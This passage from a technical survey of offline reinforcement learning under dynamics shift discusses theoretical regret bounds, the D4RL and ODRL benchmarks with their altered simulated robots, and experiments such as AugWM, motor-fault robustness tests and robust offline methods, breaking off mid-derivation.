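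Qu and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a grid with 16 states and four actions, where the target had three trapping states that the source lacked. The algorithm learned the best policy from about a million target samples, and a standard online method converged more slowly. Setting $\beta$ to 0.45 when the true value was between 0.05 and 0.4 did little harm.

This theory works best for local changes, such as a new obstacle or a blocked doorway. A change in a robot's mass alters almost every transition, so $\mathcal B$ contains almost everything and the benefit disappears. The theorem does not use the fact that these changes may all be small and share a cause.

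*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) allows transition probabilities to change everywhere, provided that the source and target are linear mixtures of the same features. In a linear mixture, the probability of each transition is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, so the source and target differ only in their weights. The learner knows the rewards and an upper limit $\Delta$ on the distance between the two sets of weights. It has $M$ source trajectories and then acts in the target for $K$ episodes. The coverage of the source data, $\tau$, is the amount of information per trajectory in the direction where the data are least informative.

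The algorithm keeps two estimates of the target's weights, one from target data alone and one from both datasets, and plans using only weights compatible with both. Its regret, the total return lost over the $K$ episodes compared with the best policy, is at most of order

$$\min\left\{\left[BH^2d\sqrt{K} + H^4d^{3/2}\Delta\sqrt{\frac{KM}{\tau}}\right]\sqrt{\log\left(1+\frac{H^3K}{\tau M}\right)},\; BH^2d\sqrt{K}\right\}$$

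where $B$ is a known limit on the size of the weights and logarithmic factors are omitted. The expression after the comma is the guarantee without source data, so a bad source log does not worsen it.

As $M$ grows, the part of the bracketed expression without $\Delta$ becomes negligible, leaving a quantity proportional to $\Delta K/\tau$ that does not depend on $M$. Liu and colleagues described the same limit, beyond which more source data cannot reduce the error due to the shift. Better coverage can reduce the shift's effect, and the shift the algorithm can tolerate grows in proportion to $\tau$. With good coverage, about $K^2$ source trajectories and a $\Delta$ of about $1/K$ are enough for the regret to grow only logarithmically with $K$. For 1,000 target episodes, that means roughly a million source trajectories and a shift of 0.001, ignoring constants. Zhang and Sinclair proved a lower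 bound for good coverage that nearly matches this regret but differs in its dependence on $d$ and $H$.

Their coverage condition is stricter than the usual one in offline learning, where a log that covers the best policy can be enough. They give a counterexample to show why this is not enough under a shift. The best policy in the source may do poorly in the target, and a log that covers only that policy's actions may contain little about the actions the target requires. In simulations with five states and ten actions, their algorithm did much better than the online method when the shift was small and no worse when it was large.

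Both positive results assume that the learner can choose what to try in the target environment, which it cannot do offline. Their savings do not carry over to offline learning, because a fixed target log may have no records where the dynamics have changed. The negative theorem still applies to a log collected by running a behaviour policy in the target. An online learner could collect the same log, so learning from it offline cannot have a better worst-case guarantee than learning online with the same number of samples.

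## The D4RL benchmark and how it is altered to create a shift

The theorems bound how much return a policy can lose to a dynamics shift. To measure the actual loss, researchers need a log, an environment in which to run the policy learned from it, and a known difference in dynamics between the two. D4RL supplies a log and an environment, and most experiments on dynamics shift create the difference by editing D4RL's simulator.

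### What D4RL contains

Before D4RL, most papers tested offline methods on data an online agent had generated while learning. Fu and colleagues objected that real logs often come from people or hand-written controllers. Earlier work by Wu, Tucker and Nachum had found that simple baselines did about as well as new algorithms on the usual datasets. The field also had no common test procedure.

Logs from real systems would be more realistic, but scoring a policy with them is hard. The policy takes actions that the log does not contain, so somebody has to run it on the real system or estimate its return from the log (off-policy evaluation). Fu and colleagues considered such estimates too unreliable for a benchmark. They cite a 2017 ad-placement contest in which the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline despite a very large dataset. They therefore chose simulators,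 where anyone can run a policy and add up its rewards.

The 2020 paper describes 42 datasets in seven domains.

| Domain | Task | Origin of the data | Datasets | Transitions in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-MuJoCo | Make a one-legged hopper, a cheetah or a two-legged walker run | Policies at various stages of training | 12 | 100,930 to 2 million |
| Maze2D | Steer a ball to a goal | Route planner and controller | 3 | 1 to 4 million |
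| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot to a goal | Route planner and trained walking policy | 6 | 1 million |
| Adroit | Hammer a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball with a robot hand | People, trained policies and imitations of people | 12 | 5,000 to 1 million |
| FrankaKitchen | Operate a microwave, kettle, light and cabinets with a robot arm | People | 3 | 3,680 to 136,950 |
| Flow | Control vehicles to keep traffic moving | Model of human driving, or random accelerations | 4 | 1 million |
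| CARLA | Drive a car from camera images | Hand-written controllers | 2 | 100,000 to 2 million |

Several domains test whether an algorithm can combine parts of different recordings, an ability called stitching. If a dataset contains one trip from A to B and another from B to C, a good algorithm should learn to go from A to C. One of the kitchen datasets contains no complete solution, so an algorithm can succeed only by stitching.

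Studies of dynamics shift mostly use Gym-MuJoCo, which takes its name from MuJoCo, the physics engine that simulates its robots. Its datasets differ in the skill of the behaviour policy:

- **Random:** a million transitions from an untrained policy.
- **Medium:** a million transitions from a soft actor-critic policy whose training stopped early.
- **Medium-replay:** everything the agent recorded in training until it reached the medium level, which is 200,920 transitions for Hopper and about 101,000 for each of the other two robots.
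- **Medium-expert:** two million transitions, half from an expert and half from a weaker policy.
- **Expert:** transitions from the expert alone.

Better data do not always produce a better policy. In the D4RL paper, behaviour cloning scored 29.0 on Hopper's medium data and 111.9 on its medium-expert data. On HalfCheetah, it scored 36.1 on the medium data and 35.8 on the medium-expert data, which adds a million expert transitions.

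### The normalised score

Rewards have different scales in different tasks, so Fu and colleagues convert each return to a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

The random return is the average over 100 episodes of uniformly random actions. The expert depends on the domain, and for Gym-MuJoCo it is a soft actor-critic agent trained online. All returns are undiscounted.

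The HalfCheetah score of 36.1 is an example. Behaviour cloning earned a return of 4,196 per episode, the expert earned 12,135, and a random policy earns about −280:

$$100 \times \frac{4196 + 280}{12135 + 280} \approx 36.1$$

One point of normalized score equals about 124 units of return in HalfCheetah and about 33 in Hopper. Scores can exceed 100. For example, on Hopper's medium-expert data, behaviour cloning achieved a return of 3,621, compared with the expert's 3,234, which gives a score of 111.9. In AntMaze, the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so the score is the percentage of successful episodes.

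### What a standard score leaves out

In Gym-MuJoCo, AntMaze and Adroit, the domains that researchers later altered, the standard data and the standard test use the same simulated physics. A policy trained on HalfCheetah data, for example, is tested on a cheetah with the same mass, joints, gravity and floor. An ordinary D4RL score therefore measures how well a method copes with state-action shift and poor data, but not how well it copes with dynamics shift. In the example of the robot with two gaits, this would be like recording and testing on the same dry floor, where the policy that always chose the fast gait would score very well.

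Fu and colleagues acknowledged other gaps. Most D4RL tasks involve robots or traffic, and the benchmark does not explore random environments in depth, although randomness matters in finance and medicine. Its robot logs also record everything the behaviour policy could observe, which is rarely true of a hospital record.

D4RL is still widely used. The Farama Foundation, which maintains much of the field's open-source software, now hosts its code and publishes remade versions of many of the datasets in a newer library called Minari. The same method can score very differently on versions v0 and v2 of a dataset, so comparisons between papers need care. *RIFT* (Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh, November 2026) uses D4RL's Gym-MuJoCo data but tests its policies on robots with altered physics.

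### Three ways to create a shift

The simplest design, which needs no new data, is to train a policy on D4RL and then run it in an edited simulator. Ball and colleagues did this in 2021 to test their method, AugWM, over a grid of altered body masses and joint damping. Since the learner has no data from the edited simulator, this design measures how robust a policy is, or how well it can adjust while it runs.

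Liu and colleagues used D4RL as the target in their work on DARA. The policy has to perform in the standard simulator, and the learner receives a limited amount of D4RL data from it. They collected a new, larger source dataset from simulated walkers, hoppers and cheetahs with altered masses or joints.

*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses D4RL as the source. The learner receives a full D4RL dataset and a small log from an altered simulator, and the policy has to perform in that simulator.

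| Design | Source data | Target data | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered test only | D4RL | None | Altered simulator |
| DARA | New log from an altered simulator | Part of D4RL | Standard simulator |
| ODRL | D4RL | Small log from an altered simulator | Altered simulator |

For several reasons, DARA scores cannot be compared with ODRL scores, even though both combine a large source log with a smaller target log and papers report both sets of scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

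DARA and ODRL scale their scores differently. DARA uses D4RL's expert in the standard simulator as its reference, while ODRL supplies its own random and expert returns for its tasks. Suppose an expert trained in an altered HalfCheetah simulator can reach a return of only 6,000, and random actions still earn −280. A return of 4,196 would then score 71 using these reference returns, but 36 using those from the standard simulator.

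Swapping the source and target also changes the problem. For example, a hopper's foot might turn up to 45 degrees either way in the standard simulator but only 9 degrees in the altered one. If the altered robot is the source, its log contains only small foot movements, most of which would have similar results on the standard robot. The log's main weakness is that it doesn't cover larger movements. If the altered robot is the target, the source log contains many movements that the altered robot cannot perform, so many of the recorded outcomes are wrong for it.

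Finally, the two designs supply different amounts of target data, collected by different behaviour policies. A method that needs a good estimate of the target dynamics may do well with a tenth of a D4RL dataset (100,000 transitions) but badly with the 5,000 transitions that ODRL provides. A ten-point difference between a DARA result and an ODRL result could come from any of these causes rather than from the methods.

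### ODRL's altered robots

Lyu and colleagues built ODRL because researchers usually tested new methods in environments they had built themselves, so claims that a method was the best meant little. In ODRL, the source and target environments can each be live or available only as logged data. When both are available only as logged data, the problem is fully offline.

The largest group of tasks uses four simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. Each has 20 altered versions:

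- four with friction multiplied by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5;
- four with gravity multiplied by the same factors;
- six with restricted joints, made from two choices of joint and three levels of severity;
- six with resized body parts, made from two choices of part and three levels.

This gives 80 locomotion tasks. The edits themselves are small. A MuJoCo robot is described by a text file in XML format, and halving the gravity for HalfCheetah takes one changed number:

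```xml
<!-- source -->
<option gravity="0 0 -9.81" timestep="0.01"/>

<!-- target -->
<option gravity="0 0 -4.905" timestep="0.01"/>
```

The three numbers are the acceleration along the two horizontal axes and the vertical one, in metres per second squared. At each simulator step of a hundredth of a second, gravity changes the vertical speed of an airborne cheetah by 0.098 metres per second in the source and 0.049 in the target. This small difference adds up over the steps of a jump, so a jump with the same take-off speed rises twice as high and lasts twice as long in the target. A cheetah using a gait learned in the source therefore puts its feet down at the wrong moments.

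Lyu and colleagues label the levels for joints and body parts easy, medium and hard. The table gives examples, including changes to Adroit's robot hand.

| Change | Standard | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, range of hip joints | ±30° | ±24° | ±15° | ±6° |
| Hopper, range of foot joint | ±45° | ±36° | ±22.5° | ±9° |
| Walker2d, range of thigh joints | −150° to 0° | −120° to 0° | −75° to 0° | −30° to 0° |
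| Ant, size of all legs | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Hopper, size of foot | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Hopper and Walker2d, size of torso | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Hand, joint ranges of index finger and thumb | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Hand, length of finger segments | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The labels rank the changes within a row, but they do not compare severity across rows. A hard shift leaves the ant with a fifth of its hip movement, while it can make the hopper's torso two and a half times as large. Lyu and colleagues found in their experiments that even within a row, a larger change is not always harder to learn.

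### Altered mazes and hands

In the AntMaze tasks, the walls of the maze change while the robot stays the same. The mazes come in three sizes with six layouts each, 18 in all. The small layouts include an empty room, a room with a block in the centre, and L-shaped and Z-shaped arrangements. The start and goal stay where they were in the original maze, so a route learned there may now be blocked by a wall.

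Moving a wall changes the dynamics only locally, unlike changing gravity. Away from the walls, the same leg movement has the same result as before, and only transitions near an added or removed wall are wrong. The positive theorem of Qu and colleagues suits this kind of local change.

The four hand tasks keep the pen, door, hammer and ball and alter the hand. Each task has two kinds of change, restricted joints and shrunken fingers, at three levels, which gives 24 environments. The joint restrictions apply to the index finger and thumb and make grasping harder. Shrinking affects the segments of the four fingers but not the thumb. In the simulator files, these segments are a quarter as long at the hard level as at the easy level, but their masses are the same at all three levels. The test therefore changes the hand's shape without the change in weight that would normally come with it.

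Together, the three groups contain 122 altered environments.

### ODRL's target data

For each altered robot and hand, ODRL has random, medium and expert target datasets, each with 5,000 transitions. Lyu and colleagues collected the medium and expert data for the robots by training soft actor-critic directly in the altered simulator. Soft actor-critic learned nothing useful in the hand tasks, even after five million steps, so they used DARC, an online method designed for mismatched dynamics, for those tasks. Each maze has a single dataset of 10,000 transitions that mixes successful and failed trips.

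The target datasets are deliberately small because, with plenty of target data, an ordinary offline method could learn a good policy without the source data, and the experiment would not test transfer. A full Gym-MuJoCo episode lasts 1,000 steps, so 5,000 transitions amount to five complete episodes. With a million source transitions, the ratio of source to target data is 200 to 1. *MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range in this field as 10 to 200, so ODRL is at the top of that range.

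Such a small dataset is also reused many times during training. In the fully offline experiments of Lyu and colleagues, each of 500,000 training steps uses 128 transitions from each log. A target transition therefore appears about 12,800 times on average, compared with 64 times for a source transition. A network can easily memorise five episodes with that much repetition, so a method's score depends partly on how well it resists overfitting.

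Lyu and colleagues list six types of D4RL source dataset, the five described above and the complete record of a training run. Combined with 80 altered robots and three types of target data, these allow 1,440 fully offline locomotion experiments, but published studies run only a fraction of them. Won and colleagues, following two earlier papers, use halved gravity, halved friction and one medium change of body shape for each robot, which is 12 of the 80 environments. They leave out restricted joints and the extreme changes in gravity and friction. The best results in such a study are therefore evidence that a method handles moderate shifts of these types, but not that it handles the other 68 environments.

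### Imperfect simulators and biased logs

DARA and ODRL both assume that the logs accurately record the environments they came from. In practice, a hospital might have an incomplete log of real treatments and an imperfect simulator of the human body. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) introduces B4MRL, a collection of benchmarks for this situation.

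The standard MuJoCo simulator stands for the real world, and D4RL supplies a log from it. The learner may also practise as much as it likes in a second, flawed simulator. The direction of the shift is the same as in DARA, but the source is a live simulator and not a log. Linial and colleagues introduce four kinds of error:

- **Wrong dynamics.** HalfCheetah's simulator has gravity of 19.6 where the true value is 9.81, or 0.3 times the true friction. Hopper's has doubled gravity or a leg at 0.8 of its true length. In a separate driving task, the simulated road has 15 cars and the test road has three.
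- **Missing or noisy observations.** The simulator sets one variable to zero or adds random noise to all of them.
- **Noisy actions.** The simulator adds noise to each action before carrying it out.
- **Hidden confounding.** The log omits information that the behaviour policy used to choose its actions.

Hidden confounding can look like a dynamics shift even though no environment has changed. Linial and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step problem that could describe a choice between two treatments. Two thirds of patients have a mild illness and the rest have a severe one. Treatment A works for half of the mild cases and a quarter of the severe ones. Treatment B works for a third of the mild cases and a sixth of the severe ones, so A is better for both groups. But doctors give A only to severe cases and B only to mild ones.

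If the log omits severity, A appears to work 25% of the time and B 33%, so an algorithm will choose B. But A would work 42% of the time if everyone received it, and B only 28%. More records of the same kind would not correct the mistake. The frequencies in the log differ from the probabilities under the new policy, as they do under a dynamics shift, but here the difference comes from how the doctors chose treatments.

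Linial and colleagues created confounding in D4RL by removing one of the behaviour policy's inputs from the log. The table shows normalised scores on HalfCheetah with medium-expert data, averaged over three runs. The removed input is the robot's vertical speed, and gravity in the simulator is doubled. H2O uses both the log and the simulator, and adjusts the values of simulated transitions according to how far they depart from the real data. HyMOPO is a version of MOPO that uses the log to learn a correction to the simulator's predictions.

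| Method | Learns from | Complete log | Log without vertical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | Simulator | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| TD3+BC | Log | 84.3 | 74.3 |
| MOPO | Log | 49.2 | 2.9 |
| H2O | Both | 41.2 | 18.7 |
| HyMOPO | Both | 95.1 | 27.0 |

HyMOPO largely overcame the simulator's wrong gravity when the log was complete, but did worse than the simulator alone when the log lacked the vertical speed. A complete log could also hurt if its data were poor. With a simulator that had too little friction, soft actor-critic scored 65.9 without any log, while HyMOPO scored 40.0 and H2O 30.4 when they also used random data.

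Linial and colleagues attribute the losses in the last column to confounding, but another of their experiments suggests that, at least for HyMOPO, most of the loss comes from not knowing the vertical speed. They collected new medium-quality data with a behaviour policy that could not observe the vertical speed either, which removes the confounding but leaves the variable missing. HyMOPO scored 37.1 on those data and 35.2 on the confounded medium data, compared with 72.9 on the complete medium log. It is hard to control a running robot or predict its motion without knowing whether its body is rising or falling.

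### How well altered benchmarks represent real shifts

In a simulator, an experimenter can change gravity alone and attribute any change in a fixed policy's return to it. Real shifts usually involve several changes at once. A robot that picks up a load has a different mass and balance and more friction at its feet, and its motors may also be worn. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that several shifts can occur together in reality, but each of their tasks contains only one. A method that succeeds with halved gravity and with halved friction separately may still fail when both are halved.

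Some of the single changes are also unrealistic. Friction at a tenth of normal could represent ice, but no robot on Earth will experience gravity of 49 metres per second squared, five times the normal value. Such a task can still show how a method fails. Its normalised scores need caution, though, because the expert's return counts as 100 even if the expert can barely move. If the expert earns little more than a random policy, small differences in return become large differences in score.

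The benchmark also makes the problem easier by correctly labeling every record as source or target and by having exactly two environments. Many methods depend on these labels, for example to train a classifier that distinguishes the two logs. In practice, a hospital's records may mix many kinds of patient without such labels, and a robot's joints wear gradually, so there may be no clear point at which the old dynamics end.

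Another simplification is that all these designs keep the rule for scoring a transition fixed. Won and colleagues point out that the same action in the same state can still earn a different reward when the dynamics change. Guo and colleagues give the example of Ant, whose reward depends on how far it has moved forward by the next state. On a slippery floor, the same push moves it a shorter distance and earns a smaller reward.

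The usual simulation lemma assumes equal rewards $r(s,a)$, so it does not cover this effect. A method that corrects the recorded next states but keeps the recorded rewards would not remove this error.

The benchmarks are easier in one respect because they are deterministic, so a single target record shows what an action does in a given state. By contrast, two patients with the same recorded state can respond differently to the same dose, so five episodes of patient data would reveal much less about the dynamics than five episodes of Hopper.

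The choice of settings is a less visible problem. Fu and colleagues warned that tuning a method in the test simulator makes results too optimistic, since someone with only a log cannot do so. They proposed tuning on some tasks and testing on others. Linial and colleagues used each method's published settings for the same reason. Won and colleagues, by contrast, trained with two settings, one that takes half of each batch from the source log and one that takes nothing directly from it. For each task, they reported whichever had the higher return in the target environment.

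This kind of selection can have a large effect. When Won and colleagues reran IQL with the same selection rule, its scores in eight settings totaled 360. The published IQL scores for those settings, which they used in their main comparison, total 232. Differences in implementation may explain part of this gap, but the gap is large enough to change the ranking of methods.

The most important limitation is that the altered environments are still simulated. Lyu and colleagues describe their tasks as transfer from one simulation to another, and the ODRL project page lists more real-world tasks as a plan. In all three designs, the same physics engine generates the source and the target, so both have the same contact equations, exact sensors and no delays. A method could do well by relying on these shared features, which a real robot would not have.

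## Experiments that change the environment after training

Several studies train policies only on standard D4RL data and then test them in simulators with an altered robot.

### Changed mass and damping

Ball, Lu and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this kind in *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment*. They trained MOPO, which learns a model of the dynamics and penalises uncertain predictions, on D4RL data for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Then they multiplied the robot's mass and its joint damping (the resistance of the joints to movement) by constant factors. They used seven values of each factor for HalfCheetah, from 0.25 to 1.75, and five for Walker2d, from 0.5 to 1.5. This gave 49 combinations for HalfCheetah and 25 for Walker2d, including the unaltered robot in each case.

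The effect varied across the grid. With a slightly lighter body and normal damping, MOPO's policy did a little better than on the standard cheetah robot. In the worst corner of the grid, its return often fell below 1,000, meaning the cheetah hardly moved forward. Ball and colleagues reported that existing methods lost up to about 90% of their performance.

The paper's method, AugWM (augmented world models), extends MOPO. The table gives the average return over each grid, from five training runs. "Mixed" is an older name for D4RL's medium-replay data.

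| Data | Robot | MOPO | AugWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | HalfCheetah | 2,303 | 2,818 |
| Random | Walker2d | 569 | 706 |
| Mixed | HalfCheetah | 3,447 | 3,948 |
| Mixed | Walker2d | 946 | 1,317 |
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 2,954 | 2,967 |
| Medium | Walker2d | 1,477 | 1,614 |
| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 1,590 | 2,885 |
| Medium-expert | Walker2d | 1,062 | 2,521 |

AugWM helped most with medium-expert data and made almost no difference to HalfCheetah with medium data. Five of the eight gains were statistically significant at the 5% level: those for both robots with mixed and medium-expert data, and for HalfCheetah with random data. Even the improved policies were far from good. An average return of 2,885 corresponds to a normalised score of about 25 on D4RL's scale for the standard HalfCheetah.

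### How AugWM prepares for an unknown robot

AugWM trains the policy on many distorted versions of the recorded robot. For a transition from $s$ to $s'$, it scales the change in the state:

$$s'_{\text{new}} = s + z \odot (s' - s)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each component of the state has its own factor in $z$. Suppose a push raises the cheetah's forward speed by 0.2 metres per second and lowers its body by 1 centimetre. With factors of 1.2 and 0.8, the policy trains on a transition in which the speed rises by 0.24 metres per second and the body drops by 0.8 centimetres. AugWM draws new factors at random for every transition and gives them to the policy as an extra input, called the context. The policy can therefore learn to push less hard when its pushes have a larger effect.

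During the test nobody knows the right factors, so AugWM estimates them as the robot moves:

1. The policy starts with every factor set to 1, as if the robot were unaltered.
2. After each step, a simple linear model learns to predict the change in the state from the current state, using only what has happened so far in this episode.
3. AugWM divides this prediction by the change that the original model, trained on the log, predicts for the same moment. The ratio is the new estimate of $z$.
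4. The policy chooses its next action with that estimate as its context.

The estimate needs no rewards, and the linear model became accurate in fewer than 100 steps.

Ball and colleagues tested the parts of AugWM separately on HalfCheetah's mixed data. Scaling both the current and the next state, a common form of data augmentation, made the policy worse. Scaling only the next state helped, and scaling the change between the two states helped more. Estimating the context during the test added about 80 to the average return, out of a total gain of about 500, so most of the gain came from training on varied dynamics.

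Harder changes gave smaller or less consistent gains. When one leg of the simulated ant stopped working, MOPO's average return was 1,370 and AugWM's was 1,680. In one illustrated case, MOPO's ant flipped over while AugWM's kept running. With two crippled legs, the returns were 700 and 795. On a cheetah with enlarged body parts, AugWM's return was 5,194 with its context fixed at 1, but 4,968 when it estimated the context. Estimating the context also lowered the return when the body parts were shrunk. Ball and colleagues suggest that the scaling may not cover such changes, or that a linear model is too simple for them. For example, if a longer leg makes the body rotate where the original model predicts no rotation, scaling cannot correct the error because any multiple of zero is still zero.

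### The old force on a lighter body

One experiment shows how a policy can fail when the dynamics change. A simulated cheetah ran for 1,500 steps, and after the first 500, its mass fell to 75% of its original value and its damping to half.

MOPO's reward per step dropped sharply and stayed low. A trained policy is fixed, so in a given posture it applies the same torques as before. On a body with three quarters of the mass, the same force produces a third more acceleration, and the joints, with less damping, resist motion less. Ball and colleagues observed that MOPO's cheetah kept applying the old force and fell forward.

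AugWM's reward also dropped at first. Once its estimate of the context had adjusted to the change, it earned more than before, because a lighter body can run faster. MOPO lost reward only because its policy was suited to the heavier robot.

### Faulty motors

A worn or damaged motor also changes what a command does. In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024) multiplied each joint's commanded torque by a factor that stayed constant for the whole episode and was not given to the policy. The factor could range from 0.7 to 1.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah, and from 0.5 to 1.5 for Ant.

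The experiments tested two kinds of fault. Random faults used a newly drawn random factor for each joint in every episode. Worst-case faults came from differential evolution, a search that starts with a population of random candidates, combines and mutates them, and keeps those that lower the return most. The search ran separately for each trained policy, for 30 generations of 45 to 120 candidates.

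Three offline methods (BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL) learned from D4RL data. Three online methods (PPO, soft actor-critic and TD3) learned by acting in the standard simulator. Neither group encountered faults during training. The table shows the average return of each group over 1,000 episodes per method.

| Robot | Training | No fault | Random faults | Worst-case fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Offline, expert data | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
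| HalfCheetah | Offline, medium-expert data | 9,756 | 7,439 | 1,817 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline, medium data | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline, expert data | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Offline, medium-expert data | 4,323 | 3,483 | 1,459 |
| Ant | Offline, medium data | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |
| Hopper | Offline, expert data | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
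| Hopper | Offline, medium-expert data | 2,289 | 1,359 | 462 |
| Hopper | Offline, medium data | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |

These averages are recalculated from the results for the individual methods. Two averages printed in the paper, both for Hopper with medium-expert data, do not match those results. The paper gives 1,262 for random faults, where the methods average 1,359, and 700 for the worst case, where they average 462. The second error would make medium-expert data look like the best choice for a faulty Hopper, but medium data did better.

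Under the worst-case fault, the offline cheetahs trained on expert data kept 6% of their normal return, while the online cheetahs kept 58%. The offline cheetahs trained on medium data had a much lower normal return but kept 59% of it. A user who expects serious motor faults would therefore do better with the medium data, even though it comes from a weaker behaviour policy.

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline methods are more vulnerable than online ones to both random and worst-case faults. The evidence is weak for random faults. On HalfCheetah, agents trained offline on expert data lost 28% of their return, compared with 17% for online agents, but their return was still higher. On Hopper, offline and online agents lost similar shares of their return under both kinds of fault. The large differences come from worst-case faults on HalfCheetah and Ant.

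The paper also appears to describe the test incorrectly. Its pseudocode uses the faulty torque to compute the reward but the original, healthy torque to move the simulated robot. Running it as written would leave the dynamics unchanged and alter only the reward's small penalty for effort. For HalfCheetah, a 30% increase in all six torques could raise that penalty by at most 0.41 per step, or 414 per episode. TD3+BC's return fell by more than 10,000, so the actual experiment almost certainly applied the faulty torque to the robot.

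### Why training on altered actions did not help

Online agents often become more robust by training with disturbances. Ayabe and colleagues tried this offline. They multiplied the recorded actions in D4RL's expert data by random or worst-case fault factors, then retrained the three offline methods on the modified data.

With random factors, the results barely changed for Hopper and Ant, but HalfCheetah did worse on average, mainly because of IQL. With worst-case factors, the policies could no longer run properly even on a robot without a fault. HalfCheetah's average return fell from 10,814 to 857 without a fault, and from 595 to 21 with the worst fault.

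The altered records were false because each paired a different action with the next state and reward that had followed the original action. As Ayabe and colleagues explain, the policy cannot learn to correct for a fault from data that do not include the fault's effects.

Training on such records can change a policy's commands in the wrong direction. Suppose a motor delivers 70% of the commanded torque and the robot needs a torque of 1. The correct command is $1/0.7$, or about 1.43. The altered dataset replaces the original command of 1 with 0.7 and keeps the outcome of 1. A policy that imitates this record commands 0.7, and the faulty motor delivers 0.49, because the altered data and the motor each scale the command by 0.7.

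This may also explain why cheetahs trained on the worst-case actions scored higher with random faults (1,805) than without faults (857). A random fault sometimes cancels part of the distortion they have learned.

Online training avoids the problem because the simulator supplies the true result of each disturbed action. AugWM instead keeps the recorded action and changes the outcome. The invented outcomes may not match any real robot, but the policy still learns that the same command can have different effects.

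### Robust training on D4RL logs

Panaganti and colleagues tested robust fitted Q-iteration on D4RL's medium data for Hopper and HalfCheetah. The method trains against the worst case in a set of environments around the source environment. They built it on BCQ and compared it with a version without the worst-case step.

The robust version sometimes did much better than the ordinary one. When Hopper's joint damping changed by 30%, the ordinary version's return was about 1,400 and the robust version's was about 3,000, nearly as high as on the unaltered robot. When the stiffness of HalfCheetah's joint springs changed by more than half, the ordinary version's return was about 4,300 and the robust version's was about 5,500. The robust version also did better when Hopper's gravity or joint friction changed.

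Robust training made little difference when Hopper's thigh joint became stiffer or the range of its motor commands changed. It also made little difference when HalfCheetah's joint damping changed, although it had doubled Hopper's return under changes to the same property. Panaganti and colleagues think the data were not representative enough for these changes.

Another of their experiments supports that explanation. They collected a second, more varied Hopper dataset using a policy that took random actions 30% of the time. With this dataset, robust training did help when the range of motor commands changed. However, they had trained the policy with a restricted range of commands, so the dataset may have helped because it was more varied or because the policy had already adapted to a similar restriction.

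It is less clear why robust training worked where it did. These simulators are deterministic, so none of the altered robots was in the total variation set that the algorithm guards against. With a fail state worth 0 and only one possible next state for each action, the exact robust backup reduces to

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma(1-\rho)\max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

This formula is an ordinary backup with a smaller discount factor. Panaganti and colleagues used a radius of $\rho = 0.5$ for Hopper, which lowers the discount from 0.99 to 0.495. The formula contains no information about damping, gravity or springs. Their neural networks only approximate the formula, so the trained policies may differ from the ones it implies. The gains in these simulators are real, but the theory does not predict which changes a policy will tolerate.

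They also chose the radius by trying values from 0.2 to 0.6. If they compared those values on the altered robots, someone without access to such robots could not choose a radius the same way.

### Disturbed observations

Other robust offline methods address errors in the policy's observations. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, first showed the problem with CQL. They trained it on D4RL's medium data for Walker2d, then gave each observation the shift, within a small range, that changed the policy's action most. Even small shifts reduced performance considerably. CQL's value estimates varied sharply between neighbouring states, so a tiny error in the observation could lead to a very different action.

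RORL trains several value networks and penalises large differences in value between a recorded state and the worst-case state near it. It also trains the policy to act similarly in both. Smoothing the values can spread high values from recorded states to unfamiliar and possibly dangerous ones, so RORL lowers the values of nearby states and actions where its networks disagree. Adding smoothing to CQL made it much more resistant to the disturbed observations.

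This test disturbs the policy's observations but leaves the robot's physics unchanged. A smooth policy may still help after a dynamics shift, since the altered robot will often reach states slightly different from those in the dataset. But smoothness does not make the policy reduce its usual force when that force is now too strong. A good score with disturbed observations is therefore only indirect evidence of how the policy would perform with a changed mass or a faulty motor.

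### A second shift after training on two environments

A robot may keep changing after engineers have collected data from it. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this case with three environments. The learner had a large source log and a smaller target log, as in the DARA design. The researchers then tested it in an altered version of the standard simulator. The alterations either appeared in neither log or only roughly resembled those in the source log.

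The first experiments tested IGDF, a method that filters source data by their similarity to the target data. It trained a policy on D4RL's full expert dataset and a million transitions from a Hopper with restricted joints. Restricting the joints of the standard Hopper during testing lowered the policy's score by 41% at ODRL's medium level and 72% at the hard level. When IGDF had only a tenth of the D4RL data, a change to the body's shape at the easy level lowered the score by 67%, compared with 22% when it had all the data.

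Qiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A small log gives an imprecise estimate of the target environment's dynamics, and the policy comes to depend on the errors in that estimate.

Their method, DROCO, builds on IQL and changes the backup for source data. It first trains seven networks on the target log to predict the next state. For each source record, the networks make seven predictions of where the same action would lead in the target. DROCO finds the prediction with the lowest value and calculates the penalty

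$$u = V(s') - \min_i V(s'_i)$$

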